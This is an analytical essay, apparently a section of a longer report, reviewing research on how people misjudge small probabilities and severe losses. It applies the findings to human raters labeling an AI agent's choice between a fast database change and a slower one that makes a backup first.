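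Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, found a similar pattern in 153 students. When the students chose between drugs, a rule that ignores probability best described the choices of about 61% of them. This held both for students told to hurry, who took about three seconds per choice, and for students told to take their time, who took about five. Giving raters more time may therefore not help much. Pachur is an author of all three studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

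### Is the problem a missing number?

A less dramatic explanation for the shock result is that people can multiply $20 by 1% but have no number for a shock. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue in *Valuing Money and Things* that outcomes other than money usually aren't numeric and are hard to combine with a probability. In one of their experiments, as Suter and colleagues describe it, people who had first put a price on a consumer item were as sensitive to probability in a gamble involving the item as in a gamble for money.

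The missing number probably isn't the whole problem. Suter and colleagues showed half of their students each side effect together with the price that the student had given for avoiding it. Minimax best described 22.5% of these students, compared with 31% without the prices, a difference small enough to be chance. In the money gambles, students were also less sensitive to probability when the losses were more upsetting, though those losses were larger too. So emotion probably plays some part, at least for outcomes as unpleasant as hallucinations or memory loss. For the database, writing "200,000 minutes" beside the loss may not be enough to get an alarmed rater to multiply it by its probability.

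### Treating a small chance as zero

A rater can also ignore a small risk altogether. In 1977, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people insured more readily against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. They suggested that people worry about a hazard only once its probability passes a threshold. Most people who ignore tiny chances have probably never considered whether they should, unlike the philosophers who defend doing so on principle.

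In 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found evidence of a probability threshold in laboratory insurance sales. As Sunstein describes their results, people paid little or nothing to insure against risks below the threshold, and far more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it. If the threshold varies from person to person, a single small risk will produce one cluster of bids at zero and another well above the expected loss. The average bid could then be close to the expected loss even though hardly anyone bid that amount.

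*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001), a review of research on rare and serious losses, also notes the many zero bids in that experiment. It suggests that people assume the event "will not happen to me". Companies do the same. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, according to the review, chemical firms thought such an accident too unlikely to take into account. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip.

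Sunstein thinks dismissing a small risk can be sensible. One person can ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed, and a regulator shouldn't ignore that. The developer is in the regulator's position, but a rater looking at a single change is likely to think like the individual.

### What tips people towards alarm

People seem more likely to be alarmed by a small risk, and less likely to dismiss it, when they can picture the harm. In one study that Sunstein describes, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. In experiments that support this, people waiting for an electric shock had stronger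 physical reactions when the coming shock was more intense, but not when it was more likely.

Who caused the risk may also matter. Sunstein reports experiments that compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. For nuclear waste, people responded the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. They also felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by an equal risk from radon. The difference in outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. An AI agent that destroys a company's records is probably more like nuclear waste than radon, since somebody chose to build it and can be blamed, but nobody has tested this.

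People can also act on alarm more easily when someone else bears the burden of the precaution. Sunstein cites a finding that frequent flyers will give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster. Frequent flyers would bear that burden on every trip, so they have a reason to ask whether the precaution is worth it. A rater who prefers the agent that makes a copy has less reason to ask, because the rater doesn't have to wait the five minutes.

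Describing a risk over a short period can push people the other way, toward dismissing it. Kunreuther and colleagues report that people are more willing to wear a seat belt when told of a one-in-three chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than when told of a 0.00001 chance per trip. These are the same risk for someone who makes about 800 trips a year. A comparison of two agents nearly always covers a single run, which makes the risk look as small as possible and so makes people more likely to dismiss it.

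### Labels for the database change

Suppose raters compare action A, the direct change, with action B, which makes a copy first. The right label is B if the data is worth 200,000 minutes and A if it is worth 20,000. The rater's labels depend on how the rater treats the risk:

| How the rater treats the risk | Data worth 200,000 min | Data worth 20,000 min |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies probability by severity | B | A |
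| Is alarmed, and believes the copy makes the data safe | B | B (wrong) |
| Is alarmed, but compares only the worst cases | A (wrong) | A |
| Dismisses both risks | A (wrong) | A |

In the third row, minimax favours the more dangerous action. Both actions can destroy the data, so the worst case for A is losing the data, and the worst case for B is losing the data and five minutes. Real raters might not follow the rule this far, and might choose the copy because it seems more careful. We can't tell from the experiments, because an alarmed rater would have to choose between two chances of the same disaster. Sunstein's students instead paid to remove a risk completely, and in 40 of the 44 drug pairs that Suter and colleagues used, one drug had a worse side effect than the other.

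The number of raters in each row depends on how the comparison describes the harm. If it doesn't mention the harm, raters see two agents that do the same job, one five minutes slower, and most will choose A. Few are likely to ask about the risk. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an experiment on risky management decisions in which only 22% of participants sought information about probabilities. Raters who know databases well may think of the danger themselves.

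A bland warning, such as "1 in 10,000 chance of data loss", is likely to divide raters. Those who inflate small chances will choose B for both values of the data, and those who dismiss small chances will choose A for both. If the two groups are the same size, the Bradley-Terry model will give A and B equal rewards, even though every rater had a clear preference.

A vivid warning might describe customers arriving to collect rental cars and finding that their bookings no longer exist. If the description appears only beside A, more raters should choose B, which improves the labels when the data is worth 200,000 minutes and makes them worse when it is worth 20,000. An accurate warning would repeat the description beside B, since a copy can fail too, but the worst cases would then look alike and some of the alarmed raters may go back to A. The size of these shifts is a guess, because the effect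 of vividness in the Chicago experiment was not statistically reliable.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in a million

The 1% chance of a shock is 100 times the risk of action A and 10,000 times the risk of action B. Even the smallest probability in the study by Suter and colleagues, 0.3%, is 30 times A's risk. Extending their average fitted curves down to 1 in 1,000,000 gives a decision weight of about 5% for a side effect and 0.2% for a loss of money, but the students made no choices with probabilities near that low. Curves of this kind also give every nonzero probability some weight, so they can't describe people who dismiss the risk.

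People probably dismiss a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 more often than a risk of 1 in 100. Few would treat a 1% chance of a painful shock as no chance, whereas "one in a million" is almost a figure of speech for something that won't happen. A risk as small as the database's would therefore probably alarm fewer raters than the shock experiment suggests.

The arsenic and nuclear waste studies are better guides because they used risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The law students in the arsenic study paid roughly twice as much to avoid the larger risk, while the people considering nuclear waste made no distinction between the two. Each law student saw only one of the probabilities, whereas a rater comparing A and B can see both if the developer shows them. Sunstein expects most educated people to know which of two such chances is worse. Seeing both makes it easier to tell which action is safer,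 but the rater must also judge whether the extra safety is worth five minutes.

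## Insensitivity to differences between very small probabilities

A rater can respond in the same way to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a database and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, even without feeling any dread about the loss. Unlike probability neglect, this probability insensitivity does not require strong emotion. It applies to differences between small probabilities, and the same rater may respond quite sensibly to the difference between 1% and 50%.

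Insensitivity also differs from dismissing every risk below a "threshold level of concern", a term used in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020). An insensitive rater may take a 1 in 10,000 risk seriously, but take a 1 in 1,000,000 risk just as seriously. Describing the harm more plainly might calm an alarmed rater, but it won't help a rater who has no sense of how much these probabilities differ.

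### Payments that barely change with the risk

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, gave each person one probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. The average premium people would pay for insurance did not vary between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. It was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. The lottery method would therefore make one group seem to think the accident a hundred times worse than another group did.

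In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham examined the same problem in surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, injury or disease. Someone who would pay $10 to cut a risk by 1 in 100,000 should pay close to $20 to cut it by 2 in 100,000, because neither sum is large enough to change what else they can afford. Hammitt and Graham found that most earlier surveys were poorly designed to test this. They repeated one survey that had reported plausible values and found that even its answers could be seriously insensitive to the size of the risk reduction. They also ran their own telephone surveys. Overall, the payments differed proportionally less than the risk reductions did. The US Environmental Protection Agency funded research on these surveys, and its project description lists the apparent lack of sensitivity among their most significant violations of economic theory.

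People may be even less sensitive to differences between small probabilities when the probabilities are vague. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that raising an ambiguous probability of loss by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay for insurance. Worry mattered much more than their estimates of the probability, so emotion probably played a part too, and insensitivity and neglect can be hard to separate in practice. Raters who watch an agent work are in a similar position to these participants, since they aren't shown an exact probability either.

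Markets can partly compensate for this insensitivity. Kip Viscusi has collected studies in which riskier jobs pay more, and car prices reflect differences in the chance of a serious accident, although most workers and buyers have probably never compared such numbers. A minority who notice the difference can move a price. The Bradley-Terry model lacks this mechanism because it counts every rater's answer equally. If one rater in ten notices that a direct change is more dangerous and the other nine pick the faster agent, the faster agent gets the higher reward.

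### Why a small probability is hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, reports that people who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, while people who saw both offered an average of $19 for A and $27 for B.

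Psychologists use the term "evaluability" for how easily a person can tell whether a given value of an attribute is good or bad. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence on their judgment until they can compare it with another. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies in which people's preferences changed between separate evaluation (one option at a time) and joint evaluation (options side by side), and argued that evaluability explains the changes.

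A probability of 4 in 100,000 is like the number of entries. It seems small, and so does 7 in 100,000. Kunreuther and colleagues use evaluability to explain their results with the chemical plants. They found that people could judge differences between low probabilities only with fairly rich context. In particular, people needed comparison scenarios, placed on the same scale of probability, that called up their own feelings of risk. The experiments used familiar dangers such as fatal car accidents for comparison. (Visual aids and risks pooled over many occasions are other ways to give such numbers meaning.)

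People remain insensitive to differences between very small probabilities in some surveys where they consider several risks together, so the side-by-side comparisons used in RLHF may not solve the problem, even if they make the probabilities easier to evaluate. Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues reported in 1985 that more than 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death despite a large change in the probability. In a later study they found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

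Those respondents were still naming prices. A rater only has to choose, which might be easier.

### Choosing between two small risks

In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested choices of this kind with chances of loss as low as 1 in 10,000. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The first experiment had 519 participants after exclusions for failing an attention check. Each participant received a fixed $1.25 and started with between 3,000 and 7,000 points. Participants could exchange points left at the end for a bonus of 10 cents per 1,000.

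Participants chose between a safer option and a riskier one that paid more. For 266 of them, the safer option had no risk and gave a 50% chance of winning 5 points, while the riskier option had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything. The other 253 could lose everything with either option. The chance was 1 in 10,000 with the safer option and 15 times higher with the riskier one.

Participants first made a single choice. Before learning the result, they chose a policy for 2,000 further plays, which a computer would simulate. They could take the same option every time or switch between the two options at points they specified. Fewer than 20% chose to switch.

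The second experiment used the same design with 485 new participants, but the chance of losing everything was about ten times higher. The table gives the approximate share of participants who chose each option. The percentages are calculated from the test statistics that Perfors and Van Dam report, assuming groups of equal size in Experiment 2. The percentages for policies leave out participants who switched.

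| | Safer option has no risk | Both options have a risk | Option with the higher expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, single choice | 56% safer | 69% riskier | Riskier below 5,000 points, safer above |
| Experiment 1, policy | 71% safer | 57% riskier | Safer |
| Experiment 2, single choice | 60% safer | 57% riskier | Safer |
| Experiment 2, policy | 74% safer | About even | Safer |

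In both experiments, people tended to choose the safer option when it had no risk. When the safer option also had a small risk, most people making a single choice took the riskier one.

### How strong the reversal is

The strongest preference for the riskier option, 69% in the first row, is not clear evidence of a mistake. Taking the riskier option once was better on average for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points, and only slightly worse for someone with 7,000. The two options break even at 5,000 points, where an extra 14 in 10,000 chance of losing everything means an average loss of 7 points, so the riskier option must have earned about 7 points more per play. At 7,000 points, the average loss from the extra risk is 9.8 points, so choosing the riskier option gave up about 3 points, or three hundredths of a cent.

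Experiment 2 was the only one in which the safer option had the higher expected value at every starting balance. The reversal was much weaker there, as the tendency to choose the riskier option was barely significant in single choices (p = 0.041) and disappeared for policies. Perfors and Van Dam take this as a sign that people register the difference in probability on some level. Still, roughly half of those who stuck to one option chose the riskier one, even though always taking the safer one would have put them about 2,600 points ahead on average.

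The policy choices in Experiment 1 are also hard to defend. An option with a 15 in 10,000 chance of losing everything on each play has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 2,000 plays, compared with about 18% for an option with a 1 in 10,000 chance. In simulations, the safer policy came out roughly 3,000 points ahead, but a small majority of participants preferred the riskier one. Asking about 2,000 plays instead of one made people more cautious, but not enough for a majority to choose the safer option when both were risky.

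The two groups in each experiment differed in their payoffs as well as in the presence of a second risk, so some of the shift between groups may reflect the points on offer. But the shift was large. The share choosing the riskier option in a single choice rose from 44% to 69% in Experiment 1 and from about 40% to 57% in Experiment 2. The size of the shift is probably a better measure of the effect than whether the share crossed 50%.

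Participants could lose at most 70 cents of their starting bonus. Perfors and Van Dam acknowledge that this is not a catastrophe and note that researchers can't ethically impose a real one. The small stakes would be a serious weakness in a study of insurance, but they matter less in a study of raters, because raters lose nothing if an agent destroys a stranger's database, and many of them, like the participants, do short online tasks for modest pay.

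### The size of the loss

The number of points at stake had no detectable effect on people's choices in either experiment. People with 7,000 points to lose chose the riskier option about as often as people with 3,000. In Experiment 1, this is inconsistent with maximizing expected value, because the safer option had the higher expected value when more than 5,000 points were at stake.

Perfors and Van Dam described the bad outcome as losing everything, and they suggest that this wording may have led people to ignore the number of points, even though it was always visible. They can't rule out that the difference between 3,000 and 7,000 points was too small to matter, but they think this unlikely because the difference was worth 40 cents to people who were guaranteed only $1.25. Another possible explanation is evaluability, since each participant saw only one starting balance and had nothing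 to compare it with.

A comparison that warns of "data loss" has the same problem. The phrase could describe a database that would take 20,000 minutes to rebuild or one that would take 200,000, and the correct label differs between the two. If raters respond to the phrase and not to the rebuild time, their answers will reflect neither the severity of the loss nor its probability.

### Some risk against some risk

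Inflated decision weights can't explain these choices. With a γ of 0.5, the value used earlier for the most risk-sensitive simulated raters, a 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of 4.8% and a 15 in 10,000 chance gets 7.8%. The difference between the two risks would then feel like 3 percentage points instead of 0.14. People with these weights would avoid the riskier option even when its higher payoff made it the better choice, but most people in the two-risk group chose it.

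Treating small risks as zero doesn't explain all the answers either. If everyone had done this, the riskier option would have been the more popular choice in both groups. It may still explain why 44% chose the riskier option in Experiment 1 even though the alternative was completely safe.

Perfors and Van Dam favour a third explanation, in which people record only whether a risk is present. They draw on research suggesting that people often remember the gist of a quantity but forget its exact value. When one option has no risk, the gist is enough to tell the options apart, and the safer one looks attractive. When both options have some risk, the gist is the same, so people disregard the risk and choose the larger gain, even though one risk is 15 times the other.

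Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described both parts of this pattern in 1979. People give extra weight to certainty, so cutting a risk from 1% to zero appeals to them much more than cutting it from 4% to 3%. They also tend to ignore whatever two options have in common. Perfors and Van Dam add that people can treat a risk as common to both options even when it is much larger for one of them.

### Two tiny risks to the database

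Suppose a rater thinks of the risks of action A, the direct change, and action B, which makes a copy first, as equally "tiny" and gives them the same weight, w. If the data is worth 200,000 minutes, the two actions seem to cost:

A: w × 200,000

B: w × 200,000 + 5

If the rater treats the two probabilities as equal, the expected loss cancels out and A seems better by five minutes whatever the value of w, even if the data were worth 200 million minutes. For data worth 200,000 minutes, the label is wrong, because B is better by 14.8 minutes. For data worth 20,000 minutes, the label is right, but only by luck, since the rater would have given it at any level of risk or severity. The alarmed rater who compares only the worst cases also prefers A, and a developer who sees just the label can't tell which kind of rater gave it.

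Small changes in wording could change which action raters prefer. A developer might reasonably round B's risk down to zero and tell raters that the copy makes the data safe. This reduces B's expected time lost only from 5.2 minutes to 5, but it turns a choice between two risks into a choice between a risk and a certainty. If raters split as participants did in the single choices of Experiment 1, 56% would choose B under the rounded description and 69% would choose A under the accurate one. The Bradley-Terry model would put B ahead by about 0.24 in the first case and A ahead by about 0.79 in the second. Those percentages come from a game about points and may not carry over to databases, but it is worrying that the more accurate description would lead to the worse label.

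Only severe insensitivity would reverse this label. Suppose the rater correctly feels A's risk as a loss of 20 minutes. The rater will still prefer B if its risk feels like a loss of less than 15 minutes, so A's risk only has to feel more than a third larger than B's, when it is in fact 100 times larger. Respondents who paid 20% more for a threefold reduction would be sensitive enough to prefer B, because if their response kept growing at that rate, a hundredfold difference would roughly double it. A rater whose response did not change at all over a hundredfold range, like the insurance premiums for the chemical plants, would prefer A. The label is easier to reverse when the two actions are closer in risk or when the precaution takes longer.

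Searching for the rater's break-even probability by halving the range with each question does not avoid the problem if the rater will wait five minutes to avoid any chance of disaster, however small. The search will keep moving toward zero. After 16 questions, the threshold will be below 1 in 65,536, which implies a loss of at least 327,680 minutes. After 20, the same rater will seem to value the data at more than 5 million minutes, because the estimate depends on the number of questions the developer asked and not on the data.

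### Whether seeing both risks helps

Hsee's dictionary study suggests that comparing options side by side should make small probabilities easier to use. Perfors and Van Dam showed participants both options together, with the probabilities stated, and many still chose as if the difference didn't matter. The two results are compatible because people who see both numbers can tell which risk is larger, but not how much a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 matters.

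To choose between the dictionaries, people only needed to know which had more entries, because they could tell that 10,000 extra entries outweighed a torn cover without valuing the entries precisely. With the database, the rater must weigh an unfamiliar difference in probability against a five-minute delay, which is easy to imagine. If the two actions took equally long, most raters would probably choose the safer one, but that choice wouldn't show how much delay the extra safety is worth.

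*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) reviews cases in which people's preferences reverse between separate and joint evaluation. Sunstein agrees that people find difficult attributes much easier to assess side by side, but he says the experiments don't settle whether either kind of evaluation is reliable. Joint evaluation can also direct attention to the wrong attribute. For example, raters comparing two agents that both carry some risk may first notice a difference in speed.

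In Perfors and Van Dam's experiments, seeing both options together was not enough to remove the insensitivity. The experiments can't show whether it helped a little, because no one was asked to judge the options one at a time. A developer could measure the remaining insensitivity by showing raters two versions of the same pair of actions with different risks. If the data is worth 200,000 minutes and B's risk is 1 in 1,000,000 in both versions, A is the right label when its risk is 1 in 100,000, and B is right by nearly 195 minutes when A's risk is 1 in 1,000. Raters who give the same answer to both versions are not using the probabilities, even though one of their answers is correct.

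## Compression of judgments at the ends of a scale

Compression is the tendency to treat probabilities or losses as more alike than they are. A rater may see that a 1 in 10,000 chance is worse than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and act on the difference, but still underestimate how large it is. People who compress probabilities overestimate how often rare events happen and underestimate how often very common ones do, while compression of severity leads them to rate a loss ten times larger as only a little worse. Compression differs from insensitivity only in degree, and a compressed judgment usually keeps the right order.

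### Judged causes of death

The classic evidence on probability comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 1978. They asked people how many Americans died each year from about 40 different causes, ranging from botulism, which killed very few, to heart disease, which killed hundreds of thousands. They gave each participant one figure as a starting point, telling some that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed about 1,000.

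Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The group that heard about electrocution gave lower estimates overall, so the estimates depended partly on the example. Participants also judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

Besides compression, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people gave higher estimates for dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, than for quieter causes that killed as many people. The same bias probably applies to database deletions that make the news.

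Nobody told these participants the true figures, and people who have no idea how many die of botulism tend to guess a middling number. This compression may come mostly from ignorance, but raters are usually guessing too.

### A straight line in log-odds

Researchers often describe compression with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If q is the probability a person reports, one common formula is:

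ln(q/(1 − q)) = b × ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − b) × ln(d/(1 − d))

The slope b measures how strongly a person's answer depends on the true probability, and d is the default probability towards which answers drift. The person reports every probability correctly when b is 1 and always answers d when b is 0.

For small probabilities, the odds are almost the same as the probability, so dividing the true probability by 100 divides the reported one by about 100^b. If b is 0.6, that is a factor of about 16. The 0.6 is an assumption chosen for illustration. The reported ratio depends only on the slope, but the reported level also depends on the default:

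| True chance of losing the data | Reported, default of 1 in 2 | Reported, default of 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 (action A) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (action B) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

Raters with either default correctly choose to make a copy when the data is worth 200,000 minutes. When it is worth 20,000 minutes, a copy isn't worth making. The rater with a default of 1 in 2 expects to lose about 79 minutes with A and 5 with B, so wrongly waits the extra five minutes for the copy. The rater with a default of 1 in 1,000 expects to lose 5.0 minutes with A and 0.3 with B, and narrowly makes the right choice to skip it. A developer who knew only the slope couldn't tell which of these raters had given the label.

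### Answers pulled towards a default

Enke and Graeber (2023) argue in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that people fall back on a middling answer when they are unsure how to work out the right one. They asked 500 people online to value lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a probability between 1% and 99%. Each participant named the certain payment they considered equal in value to the lottery, then said how sure they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Participants had at least some doubt in 83% of cases.

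In Enke and Graeber's straight-line fit, a one-percentage-point rise in the probability of a prize raised its valuation by about 0.73% of the prize for participants who reported no doubt, and by about 0.40% for those who were 50% unsure. Unsure participants valued unlikely prizes more highly than confident participants did, and likely prizes less highly. An earlier set of experiments, which included losses as well as gains, gave similar results.

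Enke and Graeber also made the problem harder for some participants by replacing the probability with an arithmetic expression, such as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%, which equals 10%. These participants were less sure of their answers, which were also more compressed. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the difficulty was assigned at random. If the effect carries over to raters, a developer might reduce compression by doing the arithmetic for them.

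The smallest probability in these lotteries was 1%, and the values below that depend heavily on the shape of the curve. On the straight line for participants who were 50% unsure, the values of a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance differ by 0.004% of the prize, or less than a tenth of a cent for a $20 prize. On a line in log-odds with a slope of 0.6, the first value is 16 times the second. Participants' answers changed more steeply near 0% and 100% than in the middle, which counts against the straight line, but they can't show how steep the curve is at one in a million.

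### Compression or random error?

In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu offered a rival explanation in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*. They showed that random error can make average judgments regress towards the middle even if nobody has a systematic bias. Near zero, an error has far more room to go up than down.

Suppose a group of raters knows every probability exactly, but 1 answer in 100 is a random number between 0 and 100%. Their average answer will be about 0.51% for a 1 in 10,000 chance and 0.50% for a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The averages are almost the same even though one event is 100 times as likely as the other, so a developer should be wary of averaging estimates of small probabilities. The median answer is still almost exactly right in both cases.

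Erev and colleagues also tried to explain why some studies found people's judgments too moderate and others found them too extreme. Noisy judgments can produce either result. If a researcher picks events that are truly very unlikely and averages the probabilities people report for them, the reports will seem too moderate. If the researcher picks the very low reports and checks how often those events happen, the reports will seem too extreme, because some of the reports were low only by chance.

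The two explanations require opposite corrections. Suppose a rater reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If the rater has a slope of 0.6 and a default of 1 in 2, the true chance is about 1 in 100,000, and the developer should move the estimate further from even odds. Suppose instead that the answer contains random error, that true and reported log-odds are equally spread around even odds, and that their correlation is 0.6. The best estimate of the true log-odds is then 0.6 times the reported value, which gives a chance of about 1 in 64, more than 1,500 times the first estimate.

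A developer could try to tell random errors from a steady pull toward the middle by asking each rater the same question many times, with enough other questions in between that the rater doesn't remember the answer. The median should be near the truth if the errors are random, and should remain compressed if there is a steady pull. Both probably contribute to compression. Enke and Graeber found that people who were less sure of a valuation also changed it more when they saw the same lottery again. They also point out that their formula fits a person who starts from a default and adjusts too little just as well as one who sometimes answers at random.

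### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect than any of these. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the chance of various catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. Its 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% for the experts, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for the graduates.

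The institute then asked the graduates again in a different way. It first showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10,000,000 for a newborn becoming a US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell enormously:

| Event by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples |
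| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell 750,000-fold and the second 600,000-fold. The format and the examples changed together, so the survey can't show which caused the drop. Respondents may have taken the examples as a sign that extinction belongs among very rare events, and the median is not far from the figure for becoming president. But the format could also matter by itself. In other experiments on rare hazards, people's estimates depended strongly on whether they filled in "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and showing them comparison risks did not reduce the difference.

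*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when they read it as a percentage than when they read it as "1 in 20 people". If so, people would need a larger percentage to express the same level of worry, which is consistent with the direction of the institute's result. It's hard to believe that this accounts for a factor of 750,000. Percentages may also discourage small answers more directly, because the smallest whole-number percentage above zero is 1%.

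*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also reports a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, from a separate sample of 395 people in the United States. The figure can therefore be replicated, but the institute's second survey shows that a replicated answer isn't necessarily a stable belief.

Most of the graduates probably had no firm estimate and took their sense of a reasonable number from the question. Ordinary compression is not enough to explain the change. If they had a fixed belief and a slope of 0.6, their default would have had to move by a factor of more than 500 trillion to shift the answer that far. Their relative answers changed much less, with the median for AI going from 40% of the median for all causes in the first format to 50% in the second. This is weak evidence that people's relative judgments are steadier than their absolute ones, because it comes from only two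 events, one of which is part of the other.

An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised its staff. The employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be large, and most raters are more like the college graduates than like either group.

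*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes plans to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the true probability is known, and to ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. The problem was still open a year later, when Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The journal version of the tournament results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or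 unprecedented events.

### Scales for how bad a harm is

Unlike probability, severity has no upper limit, but a rating scale imposes one. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for training language models to be safe, labels harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. A severe harm to one person and a severe harm to a million people can both get the top label, and they then can't be told apart from the labels alone.

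Longer scales can also cause errors if a developer treats the ratings as amounts of loss. Suppose a rater uses a scale from 1 to 7, starting with 1 for a loss of one minute and moving up one point whenever a loss is ten times larger. To the nearest point, a five-minute delay gets a 2, losing data worth 20,000 minutes gets a 5, and losing data worth 200,000 minutes gets a 6. This is a sensible way to fit very different losses onto a short scale, but the developer will conclude that losing data worth 200,000 minutes is only three times as bad as the delay. The probability of loss needed to justify a five-minute delay to copy the data then rises from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 3, so the agent will almost never make a copy.

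The developer can correct most of this compression by finding out how the rater uses the scale and converting the points back into minutes. This doesn't work at the scale's ceiling, where a loss of a million minutes and a loss of a billion both get a 7, because the rating doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

Compression persists even when the scale has no upper limit. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Participants could name any sum, but the average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A limited budget could explain the pattern only if $80 was already close to the most that people could spare.

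People can also be less sensitive to deaths when many others are at risk. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 for one that threatened 290,000. Saving 9,000 lives is worth the same in both cases, but it seems small when 290,000 people are at risk. A rater might similarly judge the loss of 10,000 records more harshly in a small database than in a huge one.

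Asking people for choices instead of numbers doesn't necessarily help. In Perfors and Van Dam's gambles, the amount at stake had no detectable effect on people's choices.

### When extremes count for more

Extreme values don't always get too little weight. In *Over- and Underweighting of Extreme Values in Decisions from Sequential Samples*, Clarmann von Clarenau, Appelhoff and colleagues (2024) showed 586 people rapid sequences of eight numbers, four red and four blue. Some participants judged whether the average of all eight was above or below the middle of the range. Others judged whether the red or the blue numbers had the higher average.

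The researchers rescaled each number so that the middle of the range was 0 and the ends were −1 and 1, then modelled its weight as its distance from the middle raised to a fitted power k. With k = 1, a number halfway to the end counts half as much as a number at the end. The mean k was 0.66 for people judging a single average, so a halfway number counted about 63% as much as an extreme one (leaving aside a small bias in the fitted model). For people comparing the two colours, k was 1.86, and a halfway number counted about 28% as much. The extremes therefore had too little influence in the first task and too much in the second.

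In simulations, each distortion could help a person whose decisions contain random error. Compression helped when each number was easy to process. When attention was scarce, concentrating on the few most informative numbers worked better. The two-colour task was harder because high red and high blue numbers count in opposite directions.

Raters also compare two things, but the experiment doesn't show that they will give a catastrophe extra weight. Its extreme values were single digits such as 1 and 9, or round hundreds such as 100 and 900, and they appeared regularly. Participants didn't have to imagine a harm or weigh a tiny probability. The result is more relevant to a rater who watches many simulated outcomes of two agents in quick succession, where one ruined database might dominate the rater's impression. The experiment does show that a developer can't assume the same compression for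 every task and correct for it with one fixed curve.

### Whether comparisons avoid the ceiling

Comparisons partly solve this problem when the outcomes are certain, because a rater only says which of two outcomes is worse and never has to place either on a scale. Someone who compresses severity still knows that losing 200,000 minutes is worse than losing 20,000, and a comparison records that order correctly even if both losses would get the top rating.

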